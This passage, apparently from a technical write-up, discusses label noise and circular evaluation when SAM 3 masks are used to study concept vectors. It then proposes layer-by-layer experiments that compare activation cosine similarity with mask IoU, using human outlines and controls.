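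If SAM 3 returned no mask, all the patches in the image became counterexamples. Suppose an apple covers 32 patches in each of 100 images and SAM 3 misses 20 of the apples. The classifier then learns from 2,560 apple patches with the correct label and 640 with the wrong one. The presence veto could cause more of these errors for descriptive phrases than for plain nouns. Checking the images without masks by hand, or leaving them out, would reduce the errors.

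This comparison can also be circular. If a concept vector comes from SAM 3's masks, its cosine map can reproduce SAM 3's mistakes, such as including an apple's shadow. If the map is then tested against more SAM 3 masks, those mistakes would count as successes. Outlines drawn by people, or a test of whether the vector changes the generated images, provide more independent evidence.

### An experiment that would connect the two measures

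No published study seems to have tested layer by layer whether two phrases with more similar activations also have higher mask agreement. SAM 3 would make this possible:

1. Choose 100 pairs of phrases, with 20 pairs each of synonyms, kinds, parts, things that often appear together (such as sofas and towels) and unrelated things.
2. For each pair, collect at least 60 photographs with human outlines. Include photographs that contain both things, only one of them or neither.
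3. Run both phrases on every photograph and save the image vectors after each of the six fusion layers. To remove what comes from the photograph alone, subtract the average over 50 unrelated phrases on the same photograph.
4. At each layer, take the cosine between the two phrases' vectors at every position and average it over the photograph.
5. Compute the IoU of the two masks twice, once on the semantic path before the presence score and once on the masks that SAM 3 returns.
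6. At each layer, calculate the rank correlation between average cosine and average IoU across the 100 pairs, and then within each group of 20.

The correlations within groups matter because synonyms will probably score high on both measures and unrelated phrases low on both. That alone could produce a strong overall correlation, even if the cosine could not tell a good pair of synonyms from a poor one. Permutation tests should shuffle whole pairs of phrases, not single photographs. If the internal cosine predicts the IoU no better than the cosine between the two text embeddings, measuring activations in the fusion layers adds nothing.

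A companion experiment could test cosine maps at each of the image encoder's 32 layers. Researchers would estimate a concept vector from the patches inside human outlines in half of the photographs, then compute its cosine with every patch in the other half. The score could be the probability that a random patch inside the outline has a higher cosine than a random patch outside it. This score needs no threshold and doesn't change if a common component raises all the cosines in a photograph equally.

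Two controls would make the score easier to interpret. One is the concept vector of another object in the same photograph, which shows whether the map picks out the right object or just any object. The other is a map that favours the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to place their subject.
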